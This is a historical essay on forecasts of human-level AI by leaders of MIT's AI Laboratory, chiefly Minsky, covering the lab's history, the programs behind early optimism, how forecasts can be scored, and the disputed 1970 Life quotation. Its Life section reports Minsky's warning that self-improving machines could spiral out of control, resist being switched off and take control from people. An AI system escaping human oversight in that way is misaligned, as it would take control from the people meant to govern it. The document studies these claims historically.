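# Forecasts of human-level AI by leaders of the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and how they fared

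## The laboratory, its leaders and what a forecast has to say

The Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was one of the first research centres devoted to artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to make computers do things that seem to need a mind. From about 1960 its founders and directors, above all Marvin Minsky, also made public forecasts of when machines might match human intelligence. The most quoted forecast, three to eight years from 1970, comes from an article in *Life* magazine, but Minsky denied the quotations in it. Later writers have often blamed such forecasts for raising funders' hopes and so leading to the funding cuts of the 1970s. Whether they are right depends on who said exactly what, and on what machines could do by the predicted dates.

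### From a room and a keypunch to a laboratory

John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, and Minsky were both 31 when they started the M.I.T. Artificial Intelligence Project in the autumn of 1958. McCarthy (1979) recalled in *History of Lisp* that they never wrote a proposal. MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics had a contract from the armed services that left its director, Jerome Wiesner, free to start anything he found scientifically interesting. When Wiesner asked what the two men needed, they named a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch to punch programs into cards. He then asked them to supervise some of the mathematics students his laboratory had agreed to support.

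Some accounts date the group to 1959 instead of 1958. One is *A Marriage of Convenience* (Chiou, Music and colleagues, 2001), a student history based on interviews and MIT's archives. However, Joel Moses, a former member interviewed for that history, put the founding conversation at "about 1958", and that year is better supported. The Computer History Museum's *LISP 1.5 family*, a catalogue of early documents, dates McCarthy's Memo No. 1 of the project to September 1958. Wiesner (1971), by then MIT's provost, also gave 1958 when he told the faculty how the group had begun.

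The group moved from the electronics laboratory to MIT's Computation Center and in 1963 into Project MAC, a much larger computing venture. MAC stood for both "machine-aided cognition", which covered the AI work, and "multiple-access computer", a machine that many people could use at the same time. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which the US Defense Department had created in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, funded the project. According to Chiou and colleagues, ARPA set aside a third of its Project MAC funds for the AI group.

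J.C.R. Licklider, the psychologist who ran ARPA's computing office when Project MAC began, knew Minsky well, and former students from Minsky's circle followed him in the post. Minsky's 1983 preface to the laboratory's early memos, *Introduction to the COMTEX Microfiche Edition*, describes a "golden age" in which for a decade the group followed the scientific directions it thought best. Minsky had good reason to remember the period fondly, but historians describe it similarly. Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, treats the freedom ARPA gave researchers as its essential contribution to the field. If that is right, the officials who approved the money in the 1960s knew the work at first hand and had little need of magazine reports to judge its progress. By Minsky's account, ARPA's attitude changed in the early 1970s, and it began trying to influence what the laboratory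 proposed.

By then the AI group had left Project MAC, with which it had never had much in common. Patrick Winston, a graduate student in the group at the time, told Chiou and colleagues that Project MAC existed to advance the art of computation, whereas the AI researchers wanted to understand the nature of intelligence. The two also quarrelled over floor space and over Multics, a large operating system that was taking much of Project MAC's money. The AI group had meanwhile built its own time-sharing system and no longer depended on Project MAC for computing. It separated in 1970, and Wiesner announced the "formal establishment" of the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory on 25 January 1971, so both years appear as the founding date. ARPA, NASA and the National Science Foundation funded the new laboratory. Winston remembered that the graduate students hardly noticed the change.

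The laboratory remained independent for 33 years. According to MIT CSAIL's *CSAIL 20/60 Timeline*, it merged with the Laboratory for Computer Science on 1 July 2003 to form the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). Both laboratories descended from Project MAC, which was founded forty years earlier to the day. "AI Lab" is a convenient name for the group from 1958 to 2003, including the years before it was formally a laboratory.

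### Who led it, and when

Five people count as leaders of the AI Lab.

| Leader | Position | Years |
|---|---|---|
| John McCarthy | Co-founder of the AI Project | 1958–1962 |
| Marvin Minsky | Co-founder, then head of the AI group; co-director of the laboratory from 1970 | 1958–1972 |
| Seymour Papert | Ran the group with Minsky; co-director of the laboratory from 1970 | Soon after McCarthy left, to 1972 |
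| Patrick Winston | Director | 1972–1997 |
| Rodney Brooks | Director; afterwards director of CSAIL until 2007 | 1997–2003 |

Minsky placed McCarthy's departure for Stanford University "around 1964", in remarks that he asked readers not to regard as history. The IEEE Computer Society's *John McCarthy* has him at Stanford from 1962, as does Stanford Engineering's obituary, *Stanford’s John McCarthy, seminal figure of artificial intelligence is dead at 84*. McCarthy therefore made any predictions after 1962 as the head of a rival laboratory, and they belong to MIT's record only as the opinions of a founder who had left.

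Minsky's titles are harder to establish. The IEEE Computer Society's *Marvin Lee Minsky* lists him as director of the Project MAC AI group only from 1968 to 1970, and of the AI Laboratory from 1970 to 1972. But Chiou and colleagues describe the group as Minsky's from the day it joined Project MAC, and they name no other head between McCarthy's departure and Papert's arrival. Minsky most likely led the group throughout and received the formal title later.

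Short biographies have been less accurate about Papert. A mathematician who had spent five years studying child development with the psychologist Jean Piaget in Geneva, he joined soon after McCarthy left, and for about a decade he and Minsky ran the laboratory interchangeably. MIT CSAIL's *Marvin Minsky* lists Minsky as director from 1970 to 1972 without mentioning Papert, but Wiesner, the provost, named the two men as co-directors in his memo announcing the appointment. The memo also shows that both were still in charge in January 1971, so Chiou and colleagues are wrong to end their joint management in 1970.

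Neither Minsky nor Papert liked administration, and when dealing with ARPA became harder they handed the laboratory to Winston. Minsky remembered this happening in the "early 1970's". *Patrick Winston*, a page from CBMM, an MIT centre for research on brains and minds, gives the year as 1972. Winston stayed for 25 years. Brooks, a roboticist, succeeded him in 1997 and led the merged laboratory until 2007, according to MIT CSAIL's *Rodney Brooks*. The forecasts discussed here date mostly from Minsky and Papert's years, and Winston and Brooks are included mainly for what they said afterwards.

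### Symbols and rules of thumb

The laboratory's early optimism grew out of programming with symbols. Most computers of the 1950s did arithmetic, but McCarthy wanted a language for "computing with symbolic expressions rather than numbers", and in 1958 he began to build one, LISP. In LISP the formula *x* + 3*y* + *z* becomes a list, (PLUS X (TIMES 3 Y) Z), which a program can take apart and rearrange even when the values of *x*, *y* and *z* are unknown. Lists can also represent a sentence, a chess position or a fact about the world. Symbolic AI is the approach that treats thinking as the manipulation of such structures according to explicit rules.

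In heuristic search, a program generates possible steps and uses rules of thumb, called heuristics, to decide which to try first. Suppose it has to solve 3*x* + 4 = 19. The rules of algebra allow it to add or subtract any number on both sides, or to multiply or divide, but they don't determine which move to make next. If the program considers only ten moves at each step, there are a million possible sequences of six steps. A useful heuristic here is to prefer moves that shorten the side containing *x*. Subtracting 4 gives 3*x* = 15, and dividing by 3 gives *x* = 5. The program thus avoids trying thousands of pointless alternatives, such as adding 4 to get 3*x* + 8 = 23.

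A heuristic is not guaranteed to work. Solving *x*² + 6*x* = 7 by completing the square starts with adding 9 to both sides, which makes the left side longer before it becomes (*x* + 3)² = 16. A program that always preferred the shorter expression would miss this method. Its programmer would have to add another heuristic, and perhaps a rule for choosing between the two. In 1960, nobody could say from experience how many such rules ordinary thinking requires, or whether anyone could write them all down.

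The two founders took different approaches. McCarthy hoped to state knowledge of the world as sentences in a formal language and have a program deduce from them what to do. Minsky worked on heuristics, reasoning by analogy and pattern recognition. Minsky said both were "obsessed" with how a mind does common-sense reasoning, and both had early results. Around 1960 James Slagle, one of Minsky's students, wrote SAINT, a program that used heuristics to solve college calculus problems.

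Before Slagle wrote SAINT, solving such problems seemed to need intelligence. Once he had shown how to do it, the problems no longer seemed to need so much, and the researchers wondered why students took so long to learn. Minsky concluded that "intelligence" refers to what people do not yet understand about minds, so its meaning shifts as they learn more. This makes it hard to judge a forecast that machines will be "intelligent" by some year, because an enthusiast can claim success as soon as a program does something difficult, and a sceptic can reply that the task never needed intelligence.

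### The four parts of a forecast

A forecast that anyone can check has four parts: a capability, a date, a degree of confidence and the conditions on which it depends.

The capability is what the machine will be able to do. Human-level AI means a machine able to do the range of intellectual tasks that an ordinary person can do. In 1983 Minsky gave his everyday definition of the field, that AI concerns "performances that a person needs intelligence to do", and a single performance is enough to satisfy it. SAINT was AI in that sense because it could integrate functions, but it was nowhere near human level because it could not also read a newspaper or find its way home, as a student can. Forecasters often meant something else, such as a chess champion or a machine that surpasses people altogether, and it would be unfair to judge them on a claim they did not make.

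A statement about a capability is an aim if it gives no date. In his paper "Programs with Common Sense", McCarthy wrote of "a system which is to evolve intelligence of human order", a phrase that Stanford Engineering quotes in his obituary. This is one of the plainest statements of the goal from the period, but the passage of time could not prove it wrong because it sets no deadline.

Some forecast dates are easier to check than others. "In three to eight years", said in November 1970, covers the period from November 1973 to November 1978. Anyone could have checked the result at the end of that period, when Minsky was 51 and still a professor at MIT. "Within our lifetime" is harder to check because it doesn't specify whose lifetime. If the phrase covers only the founders, the period ended with Minsky's death in January 2016. If it includes their students, the period lasted at least until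 2019, when Winston died. If it includes everyone alive to read it, the period has not ended, since a reader who was fourteen in 1961 is 79 in 2026. The vaguer phrase also spares the forecaster embarrassment, because even on the narrowest reading no one can call the forecast wrong during the forecaster's life.

Confidence is the part that forecasters most often leave vague. "Will" commits a speaker to much more than "may", but neither word gives a probability. The Brier score, a standard measure, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. If the event never happened, a forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.81 and a forecast of 30 per cent scores 0.09. A forecast with only a "may" cannot be scored this way, and the most one can do is note the hedge and count the miss more lightly.

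A forecast may depend on conditions. A researcher might expect a result in ten years provided that the money continues, or that someone first solves the problem of common sense. If the condition fails, the forecast no longer applies, and we learn little about the forecaster's judgement. The condition has to be in the original statement, because people can add one after the date has passed to excuse a failed forecast.

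A forecast fails if the capability it names does not arrive within the stated period. A machine that arrives decades late does not change that result, and neither does a lesser achievement that arrives on time. Until the period ends, the forecast has neither failed nor succeeded, so a forecast of "within our lifetime" can go unscored for more than half a century.

How much a failed forecast counts against a person also depends on how we know about it. A forecast is signed if it appears in the forecaster's own text or recorded talk, and reported if we know it only through a journalist or other witness, who may have misreported it.

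## Forecasts the leaders published under their own names, 1961 to 1970

Between 1961 and 1967, Minsky made at least four public statements about the future of machine intelligence, two of which included a time limit.

### From "sooner or later" to "within a generation"

Around 1960 Minsky tried to write a book about how intelligence works. He recalled in Web of Stories' *Unexpected problems with language machines* that he did not know enough, so he wrote a long paper instead. A journal for radio and electronics engineers published the paper, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, in January 1961. In it, Minsky told the engineers that they were "on the threshold of an era" that intelligent problem-solving machines would strongly influence and "quite possibly" dominate. In the next sentence he said he did not wish to guess about the future. Near the end he wrote that he was "confident that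 sooner or later" programmers would combine many heuristic devices to build programs with great problem-solving ability. No one can score these statements because he gave no deadline.

Minsky conceded in a footnote that nobody had yet seen "much in the way of intelligent activity in machines", and he expected people and computers working together to lead the advance, perhaps for some time. In another footnote he predicted more firmly that neural networks, systems of simple brain-like elements that start with little built-in structure, would "never threaten to compete" in problem-solving power with programs that people had deliberately designed. This prediction proved wrong, because trained neural networks have since overtaken hand-written heuristics in games and in pattern recognition, two of the paper's main subjects.

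Minsky went further that spring, in a lecture series that MIT's School of Industrial Management sponsored for the institute's centennial. "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", Minsky, then 33, said in a panel discussion, and he believed that Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, agreed. This is a stronger claim than a forecast of human-level AI, because it is about machines surpassing people rather than equalling them. Greenberger (1962) published the proceedings, first as *Management and the Computer of the Future* and later as *Computers and the world of the future*. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes Minsky's remarks.

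At the same panel he offered bets on the IBM 704, a mid-1950s computer that carried out one operation at a time. He doubted that a 704 could be as intelligent as a person "in fairly broad areas", but thought one with a larger memory might be. He would bet that a properly programmed 704 could read printed letters faster than a human, and eventually handwriting too. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6 smartphone does arithmetic 2.9 million times faster than a 704.

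None of the bets had a deadline, as John Pierce of Bell Labs pointed out at once, so Minsky could win them but never lose. If nobody wrote the right program, he could answer that nobody had found it yet. But the bets do show that he thought a 704 with more memory might be enough, and that the field mostly lacked knowledge of how to program it. He told the panel that the 704 was already solving problems an order of magnitude more difficult than it had in 1958 or 1959, and the improvement must have come from the programs.

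Minsky returned to the subject in Scientific American's *Information* (1966), a special issue on computers to which McCarthy contributed the introduction. This time he argued that it was unreasonable to expect machines capable of improving themselves to become nearly as intelligent as people "and then stop". To improve itself substantially, a program would need at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solved problems and the ability to recognise an improvement when it found one. Given a model of its own workings, it could treat improving itself as another problem to solve. The programs of 1966 were "not quite smart enough" for this and could improve only programs much simpler than themselves, but Minsky expected "a rapid evolutionary process" to begin once a program had a genuine capacity for self-improvement.

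Minsky gave no date, and wrote that it was "hard to say how close we are to this threshold". If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the process could slow down at any level, including ours, and he did not explain why it would not. He did establish the more modest conclusion that human ability is not an obvious ceiling.

Two years later, de Saint Phalle used the passage in *If What We Say Is What We Mean*, in the student newspaper the *Harvard Crimson*. She quoted most of Minsky's words accurately but replaced the opening with her own. Minsky had called it unreasonable to think that machines would nearly match people and then stop. De Saint Phalle introduced the quotation with "it would be unreasonable not to think", which was probably a slip but, read literally, reverses his meaning.

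The clearest forecast is on the second page of *Computation*, a textbook on the theory of computing machines, where Minsky (1967) described a new technological revolution in "the mechanization of intellectual processes". Machines, he wrote, could already play games, learn to play them, work on abstract mathematical problems and deal with expressions in ordinary language. "Within a generation, I am convinced," he continued, "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Muehlhauser quotes the passage in full. Because these words did not pass through a journalist or an editor of proceedings, they are the best evidence of what Minsky was willing to predict.

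A generation usually means 25 to 30 years. The four statements then convert to years as follows.

| When and where | What machines would do | Time and confidence | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1961, journal article | Strongly influence an era, and possibly dominate it | "Threshold"; "sooner or later" | None |
| Spring 1961, panel discussion | Surpass people in general intelligence | "Within our lifetime"; "may" | 1961 to January 2016, if only Minsky's own lifetime counts |
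| September 1966, magazine article | Pass the human level after learning to improve themselves | "Hard to say how close" | None |
| 1967, textbook | Take over all but a "few compartments of intellect" | "Within a generation"; "I am convinced" | 1967 to between 1992 and 1997 |

No machine had surpassed people in general intelligence when Minsky died, so on the narrow reading of "our lifetime" the panel forecast failed. How badly it failed depends on what probability "may" expressed. An even chance would give Minsky a Brier score of 0.25, no better than tossing a coin, while one chance in ten would give him 0.01 and hardly make the forecast a mistake. The second reading is hard to believe because Minsky also called himself "very optimistic" about the eventual outcome.

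"I am convinced" expresses less doubt and can scarcely mean less than 90 per cent confidence, so a failure would count heavily against Minsky. But the word "substantially" in the 1967 sentence lowers the standard for success. If intellect had twenty compartments and "few" meant no more than three, a machine that had mastered seventeen would have made the forecast true, even if it fell short of human-level AI because an ordinary person could manage the other three. It would therefore be unfair to mark Minsky wrong because some human skill was still out of reach in 1997. The machines of the 1990s, however, had mastered far too little to meet even this looser standard, and the forecast still fails if a generation is stretched to forty years, which moves the deadline to 2007.

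### The programs behind the optimism

Minsky's evidence was largely the work of MIT students. His 1961 paper cited Slagle's calculus program as a thesis still in preparation. By 1966 he had newer examples and did not mention Slagle's program. The two examples he described most fully were doctoral projects by Thomas Evans and Daniel Bobrow.

Evans's program answered a type of question common in intelligence tests: figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of five others? In one problem, A shows a rectangle inside a triangle, with a dot above both. In B, the dot is gone and the rectangle is to the left of the triangle. C shows two different shapes, one inside the other, again with a dot above. The program compared A with B and formed a rule to remove the dot and move the inner shape to the left of the outer one. It then tried the rule on C and each candidate. If a candidate didn't fit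 exactly, the program removed details from the rule until it did, and it chose the candidate for which it had to remove the least. Here it picked the best answer, the figure with two shapes side by side and no dot.

Minsky thought Evans's program was significant beyond one kind of picture, because he felt sure that any analogical reasoning uses rules of the same general character. Evans's evidence suggested that the program could score at about the level of a tenth-grade pupil (age 15 or 16). However, nobody had compared it with people in detail, and it failed on a problem that depended on relations among more than two objects.

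Bobrow's program, Student, read algebra problems in English. The arithmetic was easy for a computer, but turning the words into equations was hard, as it is for schoolchildren. In one problem, Mary is 24, twice as old as Ann was when Mary was as old as Ann is now, and the task is to find Ann's age. Student worked through it in five steps.

1. It replaced set phrases with standard ones. "Twice" became "2 times", and "how old" became "what".
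2. It looked up words in a dictionary and labelled them by function, with Mary and Ann as persons and "times" as an operator.
3. It broke the text into simple sentences. The phrase "was when" refers to some moment in the past, so the program invented an unknown, *X*, for the number of years since then. The sentences now stated that Mary's age is 2 times Ann's age *X* years ago, that *X* years ago Mary's age was Ann's age now, and that Mary's age is 24.
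4. It turned the sentences into equations. With *M* and *A* for the two ages, they are *M* = 2(*A* − *X*), *M* − *X* = *A* and *M* = 24.
5. It solved them. The last two give *X* = 24 − *A*. Putting this into the first gives 24 = 2(2*A* − 24), so *A* = 18.

Ann is 18. Six years ago Mary was 18 and Ann was 12, which is half of 24.

Student could also solve some problems that left out needed information. Given a problem about how many gallons a car would use between Boston and New York, it found too few equations, so it retrieved a stored formula linking distance to fuel consumption and correctly guessed which phrases in the problem matched the formula's terms. Minsky thought that Student "probably surpasses the average person" at algebra word problems. He found its English less remarkable than its "basic capacity for understanding anything at all".

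### The argument, premise by premise

Minsky gave his reasons for optimism piecemeal in the papers of 1961 and 1966, never as a single argument. His starting claim was that thinking consists of processes that people can describe exactly. Once they have the descriptions, he wrote in Scientific American, they can turn them into "prescriptions for the design of machines". Evans had done this by proposing a theory of how a person might compare the figures, then translating it into a program. No single routine in such a program is intelligent, but Minsky did not expect to find a "seat of intelligence" in any one place, in a machine or a brain.

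He also needed to show that programs could avoid hopelessly long searches. Trying every line of play would involve some 10⁴⁰ positions in checkers and 10¹²⁰ in chess, which no improvement in hardware could make practical. Minsky gave a calculation in 1961 that explains why this did not discourage him. Suppose a problem takes twenty steps, with ten choices at each. A blind search may need 10²⁰ trials. If a program first finds four intermediate goals, the problem becomes five searches of four steps each, which need only 50,000 trials in total. Almost any ability to plan is therefore worth having, since even if the program had to try a million bad plans at 50,000 trials each before finding a good one, the blind search would still take about two billion times as many trials.

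Minsky counted about thirty experiments comparable to Evans's and Bobrow's, and the more careful ones had come close to their goals, usually after two or three years of work. He blamed most of the remaining weakness on shortages of people, time and computer capacity. Evans had stopped work when his program outgrew the computer's main memory, which made each problem take several minutes. With the very large memory Project MAC had just installed, each problem would take a few seconds. Bobrow believed that with more memory Student could handle most of the problems in a first algebra textbook.

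The last premise is that narrow abilities can grow into general ones. Minsky expected that programs would one day apply what they had learned from one kind of problem to quite different kinds by analogy. A program that could not solve a hard problem might replace it with a similar but simpler one, solve that, and adapt the solution. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had tested a simple version of this idea. If all these premises hold, general intelligence needs more work of the same kind, and self-improving programs might eventually do part of it.

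The premises about description and search are the best supported. Slagle had shown that a list of instructions was enough for calculus, and Evans and Bobrow showed the same for limited versions of analogy and reading comprehension. Evans's result is also an answer to the complaint that a computer only returns what its programmer put in. Minsky reported that he and his colleagues understood the program's concepts but had no idea how well it would do compared with people until they ran it.

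But success at these tasks was easier to judge than success in much of ordinary thinking. In the 1961 paper Minsky usually assumed that a problem came with a systematic way to decide whether a proposed solution was acceptable. An integral, for example, can be checked by differentiating the answer. Minsky liked Evans's questions because they have no uniquely correct answer, and the only standard is what highly intelligent people choose. Even so, the program had only five candidates to compare and a fixed rule for ranking them. Someone deciding how to comfort a friend has no such list or rule, and may not be sure afterwards whether the choice was right. The calculation about intermediate goals does not help there, because it assumes that the program can detect when it has reached one.

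People had also done part of the thinking in advance. Evans's program received its figures as lists of points, lines and curves, so it did not have to pick out the shapes on a page. Student's library included entries stating that Mary, Ann and Bill are people. In another problem, Student had to work out the weight of a ship's cargo from a gross weight of 20,000 tons and a net weight of 15,000. It could not, and prompted the operator for more information. The operator typed in that the cargo weighs the difference between the two, and Student subtracted and answered 5,000 tons. The whole difficulty was knowing that fact about ships, which the operator supplied, so "understanding anything at all" overstates what the program did.

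The step from several narrow programs to one general program is the weakest part of the argument, and Minsky described the problem himself. He wrote in 1966 that each program worked "only in a narrow problem area", and that nobody could make a versatile one by combining old programs, because they represented objects and concepts too differently to communicate. Slagle's program and Student could not together have solved a word problem that led to an integral, although they might seem to have had the necessary skills between them. Warren Teitelman, also at the laboratory, had built a programming system that reproduced in hours some results that had originally taken weeks of programming. Minsky hoped it would help, but a faster way to write narrow programs would still not show how to combine them.

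The successes were also selected from a mixed record. Projects in machine translation and in proving mathematical theorems had progressed much less than researchers had hoped. Minsky thought this was because researchers had manipulated complex formalisms without representing what the symbols meant. He may have been right, but more memory or staff would not remove that obstacle. An attempt at Carnegie to make a program improve its own descriptions of problems had also stopped unfinished, though Minsky thought that new programming tools could probably rescue it.

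Even if every premise is true, they don't imply a date. If 300 researchers each finish one narrow program every two and a half years, they will have written 3,000 in 25 years. Whether that is nearly enough or a tiny fraction depends on how many separate abilities an ordinary mind has, and nobody in 1967 had an estimate. Minsky's remark about the 704 comes closest to a measured rate of progress, but "an order of magnitude more difficult" has no clear unit. If difficulty means the number of possibilities in a search with ten choices at each step, a tenfold increase extends the search by only one step.

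The evidence of the 1960s therefore gave Minsky good grounds for saying "sooner or later" but much weaker grounds for saying "within a generation". Others close to the subject were more cautious about timing. Ben-Ami Lipetz, who wrote on information retrieval in the same issue of Scientific American, saw no reason to expect that computers would soon have "the equivalent of a college education". In 1968 William Henneman, the AI Lab's chief programmer, told de Saint Phalle that his colleagues were still working on problems that children solve by the age of two.

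### McCarthy, Papert and Winston

The other leaders seem to have been less willing to publish forecasts. Muehlhauser read several histories of the field and traced many published predictions to their sources, and he cites no dated forecast before 1971 signed by McCarthy, Papert or Winston. He calls his search incomplete and non-systematic, so a forecast from a lecture or newspaper interview may still turn up. He also found that most early publications on AI contain nothing about how soon their authors expected human-level AI, which makes Minsky's 1967 forecast unusual for its time.

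McCarthy was optimistic. At the 1961 panel, while still at MIT, he called Pierce's general picture of computers "almost completely false" because it was static, but he did not predict when machines would reach any particular level. The laboratory's formal plans were more practical. MIT's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* opens with the search for "principles of intelligent behavior" and then turns to immediate goals, such as controlling a mechanical manipulator by sight and getting machines to understand written language. A funder could have checked progress on these goals without having a view on when a machine would equal a person.

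The roboticist Hans Moravec attributed a much shorter timetable to McCarthy. He wrote in 1988 that McCarthy, when he started his AI project at Stanford in 1963, aimed to build a fully intelligent machine within ten years, or by 1973, which Moravec thought "plausible" for the time. Muehlhauser, who quotes the remark, treats it as some evidence that McCarthy's early expectations resembled Minsky's. But the account is second-hand, was published 25 years after the event, and concerns a laboratory McCarthy started after leaving MIT. Moravec also called it a goal, which McCarthy could have set without believing he would probably succeed.

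## The 1970 Life magazine forecast and Minsky's denial

The best-known forecast attributed to a leader of the AI Lab appeared in *Life*, a mass-circulation American weekly, on 20 November 1970. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Brad Darrach (1970) described a visit to the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California, where engineers had built a wheeled robot called Shakey. He then asked what such machines might become, quoting Minsky on this more than anyone else.

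### The robot, the ramp and the forecast

Darrach opened with a demonstration in which a scientist typed an instruction to push a block off a platform. The robot rolled down a corridor at about four miles an hour, stopping at each open door to scan the room. In the fourth room it found the block on a platform a foot high, which its small wheels could not climb. It pushed a ramp from the far side of the room against the platform, backed off, detected that only one corner was touching, and nudged the ramp until the gap closed. Then it drove up and pushed the block off. Darrach wrote that he got gooseflesh when he realised the robot was thinking the same thing he was, and he judged that the task would tax a lively four-year-old.

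Darrach wrote that Minsky made the forecast "with quiet certitude". "In from three to eight years," Minsky told him, "we will have a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being." Minsky said the machine could "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". It would then start educating itself, reach genius level within a few months, and have "incalculable" powers a few months after that.

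This forecast is much more definite than anything Minsky had published under his name. It has a date, five tests and no conditions, and the word "will" leaves little room for doubt. It also goes beyond human-level AI, which concerns intellectual tasks, because a machine that greases a car must handle physical objects. But the tests are inexact. A machine could "read Shakespeare" by turning print into speech or by explaining why Hamlet delays, and the first would be a far smaller achievement.

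Darrach wrote that he checked the forecast with other AI researchers, whom he did not name. Many thought Minsky's timetable "somewhat wishful", and "give us 15 years" was a common remark, but all agreed that such a machine would come. If Darrach reported them correctly, even those who thought Minsky too hopeful expected success by November 1985, at least seven years before the end of the "generation" in Minsky's 1967 textbook. But later in the article Darrach reported that many computer scientists, mostly hardware engineers, regarded talk of autonomous computers as "cybernetic hoopla".

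Much of the article is about whether people could keep control of intelligent machines. Researchers at Project MAC reasoned that a computer able to program a computer would soon lead to one able to design a machine more intelligent than itself, and so on without limit. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying, "I'm afraid the spiral could get out of control." Asked why people could not simply unplug such a machine, Minsky answered that switching off a system that defends a country or runs its economy is like cutting off the country's food supply. He added that the Russians were only about three years behind and would then have the Americans at their mercy. He said that once computers had control, people might never get it back, and "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Minsky and Papert thought that researchers had to solve this problem before anyone put computers in charge of systems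 that society needs to survive. Minsky also said that he had repeatedly warned the people in the Pentagon who paid for most of the research, and that they did not seem to understand.

Darrach included facts that are hard to reconcile with a wait of only three to eight years. Shakey could handle about 100 words of written English. No program could converse on a broad range of subjects or learn by browsing through a book, and machines had trouble telling spoken words from noise. Minsky and Papert had begun a two-year project to make a computer understand nursery rhymes only that autumn. Darrach did not explain how computers would get from nursery rhymes to Shakespeare or to telling a joke. The closest he came was to include a remark by the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who had taught a computer to write some programs for chemistry and was convinced that computers could learn to do the same in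 any field.

### What Raphael said about the visit

Bertram Raphael, one of three men Darrach named as heads of the Shakey project, later discussed the article with Pamela McCorduck for *Machines Who Think*, her history of AI. Muehlhauser quotes his account. Raphael said Darrach's apparent sincerity and interest had completely fooled the SRI staff. He said they were switching computer systems throughout the visit and "never demonstrated anything for him", yet Darrach wrote as if he had watched the robot hurrying from office to office. Raphael also said many of the direct quotations were "imaginary or completely out of context". McCorduck reported that AI researchers felt they were the victims of "outright lies".

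If Raphael was right, the opening scene is fiction, including the robot's speed and the writer's gooseflesh. That also weakens the Minsky quotation, which depends on the same reporter's word. A reporter willing to invent a demonstration would probably also be willing to exaggerate a quotation.

However, Raphael had first-hand knowledge only of SRI, and Minsky worked on the other side of the country. Raphael's phrase "imaginary or completely out of context" also covers both invented quotations and real ones, and he did not tell McCorduck which were which, at least in the passage Muehlhauser quotes. He also had some reason to be hard on Darrach, who had just claimed in a national magazine that Raphael's robot had abilities it lacked.

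The article's factual errors are weaker evidence than they first seem. Muehlhauser lists three: Darrach spelled the robot's name "Shaky" throughout, called Alan Turing "Ronald Turing", and claimed that the robot could travel about the moon for months without a signal from earth, collecting rocks and deciding for itself when to lay planks across a crevice. Darrach also gave Minsky's age as 42. Minsky had turned 43 that August, so this was another error unless the two men talked before his birthday.

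The wrong names show that Darrach or his editors were careless. A careless reporter can get a number wrong by accident, but can also get it right. The moon claim looks worse, and Daniel Crevier countered in his 1993 history of the field that in reality Shakey "could barely negotiate straight corridors". But Darrach wrote that the robot could do what he described if somebody gave it "the right devices" and programmed it in advance, and he had just reported the project's leaders as saying that it was capable of much more than he had seen. He may have been passing on what an enthusiastic engineer told him about a future model. Neither a misheard name nor an engineer's boast can explain how Darrach came to describe a demonstration that, according to Raphael, never took place.

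### A rebuttal without a text

Minsky denied the quotations at the time. According to McCorduck, he was "so exercised that he wrote a long rebuttal and denial" of what Darrach had attributed to him. Crevier reported that when Minsky saw the forecast in print, he "vehemently denied" making it and issued a letter denouncing the article.

The timing of Minsky's denial makes it more credible. According to Crevier, he disowned the forecast as soon as it appeared, three years before the earliest date in it, so he had no failed prediction to explain away. He may have had other motives, though. Even if he had made the forecast, it could have embarrassed him in front of colleagues, especially if he had been speaking loosely to someone he thought was sympathetic.

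McCorduck and Crevier confirm that Minsky denied saying the words, but they are not independent witnesses to whether he said them. Only Minsky and Darrach could answer that from memory.

No copy of the rebuttal seems to have surfaced. Muehlhauser ended his 2016 study by asking whether anyone still had one, and what it contained. Two obvious places to look are the winter 1970–71 issues of *Life*, which printed readers' letters, and the 1970 and 1971 issues of the newsletter of SIGART, the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on AI. The newsletter was informal, and its October 1972 issue mentioned puzzles, poems and cartoons alongside conference news (SIGART 1972). In the same issue, SIGART's chairman thanked Charles Rosen, the SRI scientist whom *Life* had pictured with the robot, for giving a tutorial talk in Boston, so a complaint about the article would have interested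 the newsletter's readers. Neither publication is known to contain the rebuttal, though that may only mean that nobody has looked carefully. There may also be a copy among Minsky's own papers.

The exact wording of Minsky's denial would matter. He might have written that he never discussed dates with Darrach, that he gave those dates for something smaller, such as a program that could follow a children's story, or that he attached a condition that Darrach left out. Each of these is a "denial of quotations", but only the first would mean that Darrach invented the forecast.

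Minsky later gave a blunter denial. According to Muehlhauser, he told the computer scientist David Stork that the quotation was "made up". Their interview is the second chapter of Stork's *HAL's Legacy* (1998; first published in 1997), a book about HAL, the talking computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

### Four to four hundred years

Minsky also told Stork that his actual view around 1970 had been "realism". He explained this with McCarthy's remark that if researchers worked really hard, they would have an intelligent system in four to four hundred years.

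The remark is partly a joke, but we can work out roughly what it implies. Suppose someone in 1970 took the range of 4 to 400 years literally and gave every doubling of the wait the same probability. The range contains about 6.6 doublings, so the first, from four years to eight, would get about 15 per cent. That makes success by 1978 unlikely but far from absurd. The generation forecast in Minsky's textbook had another 22 to 27 years to run, and the chance of success by then would be about 40 per cent. If every year gets the same probability instead, that chance falls to about 5 per cent.

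Neither figure fits the confidence that Minsky had expressed in 1967. The range would be consistent with that confidence only if he thought the answer almost certainly lay near the bottom, and then he would have had little reason to mention four hundred years. Either Minsky became much less confident between 1967 and 1970, or he became cautious later and, in the 1990s, attributed that caution to his younger self.

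The surviving sources support the second explanation. Muehlhauser searched for early uses of such ranges and found none before 1977, when an article quoted McCarthy as saying that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs. McCarthy wanted "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and thought it would take five to 500 years. A 1978 article reported his estimate that domestic robots were five to 500 years away. The first sign of Minsky endorsing such a range is from 1981, when he quoted McCarthy as having told a reporter "four to 400 years".

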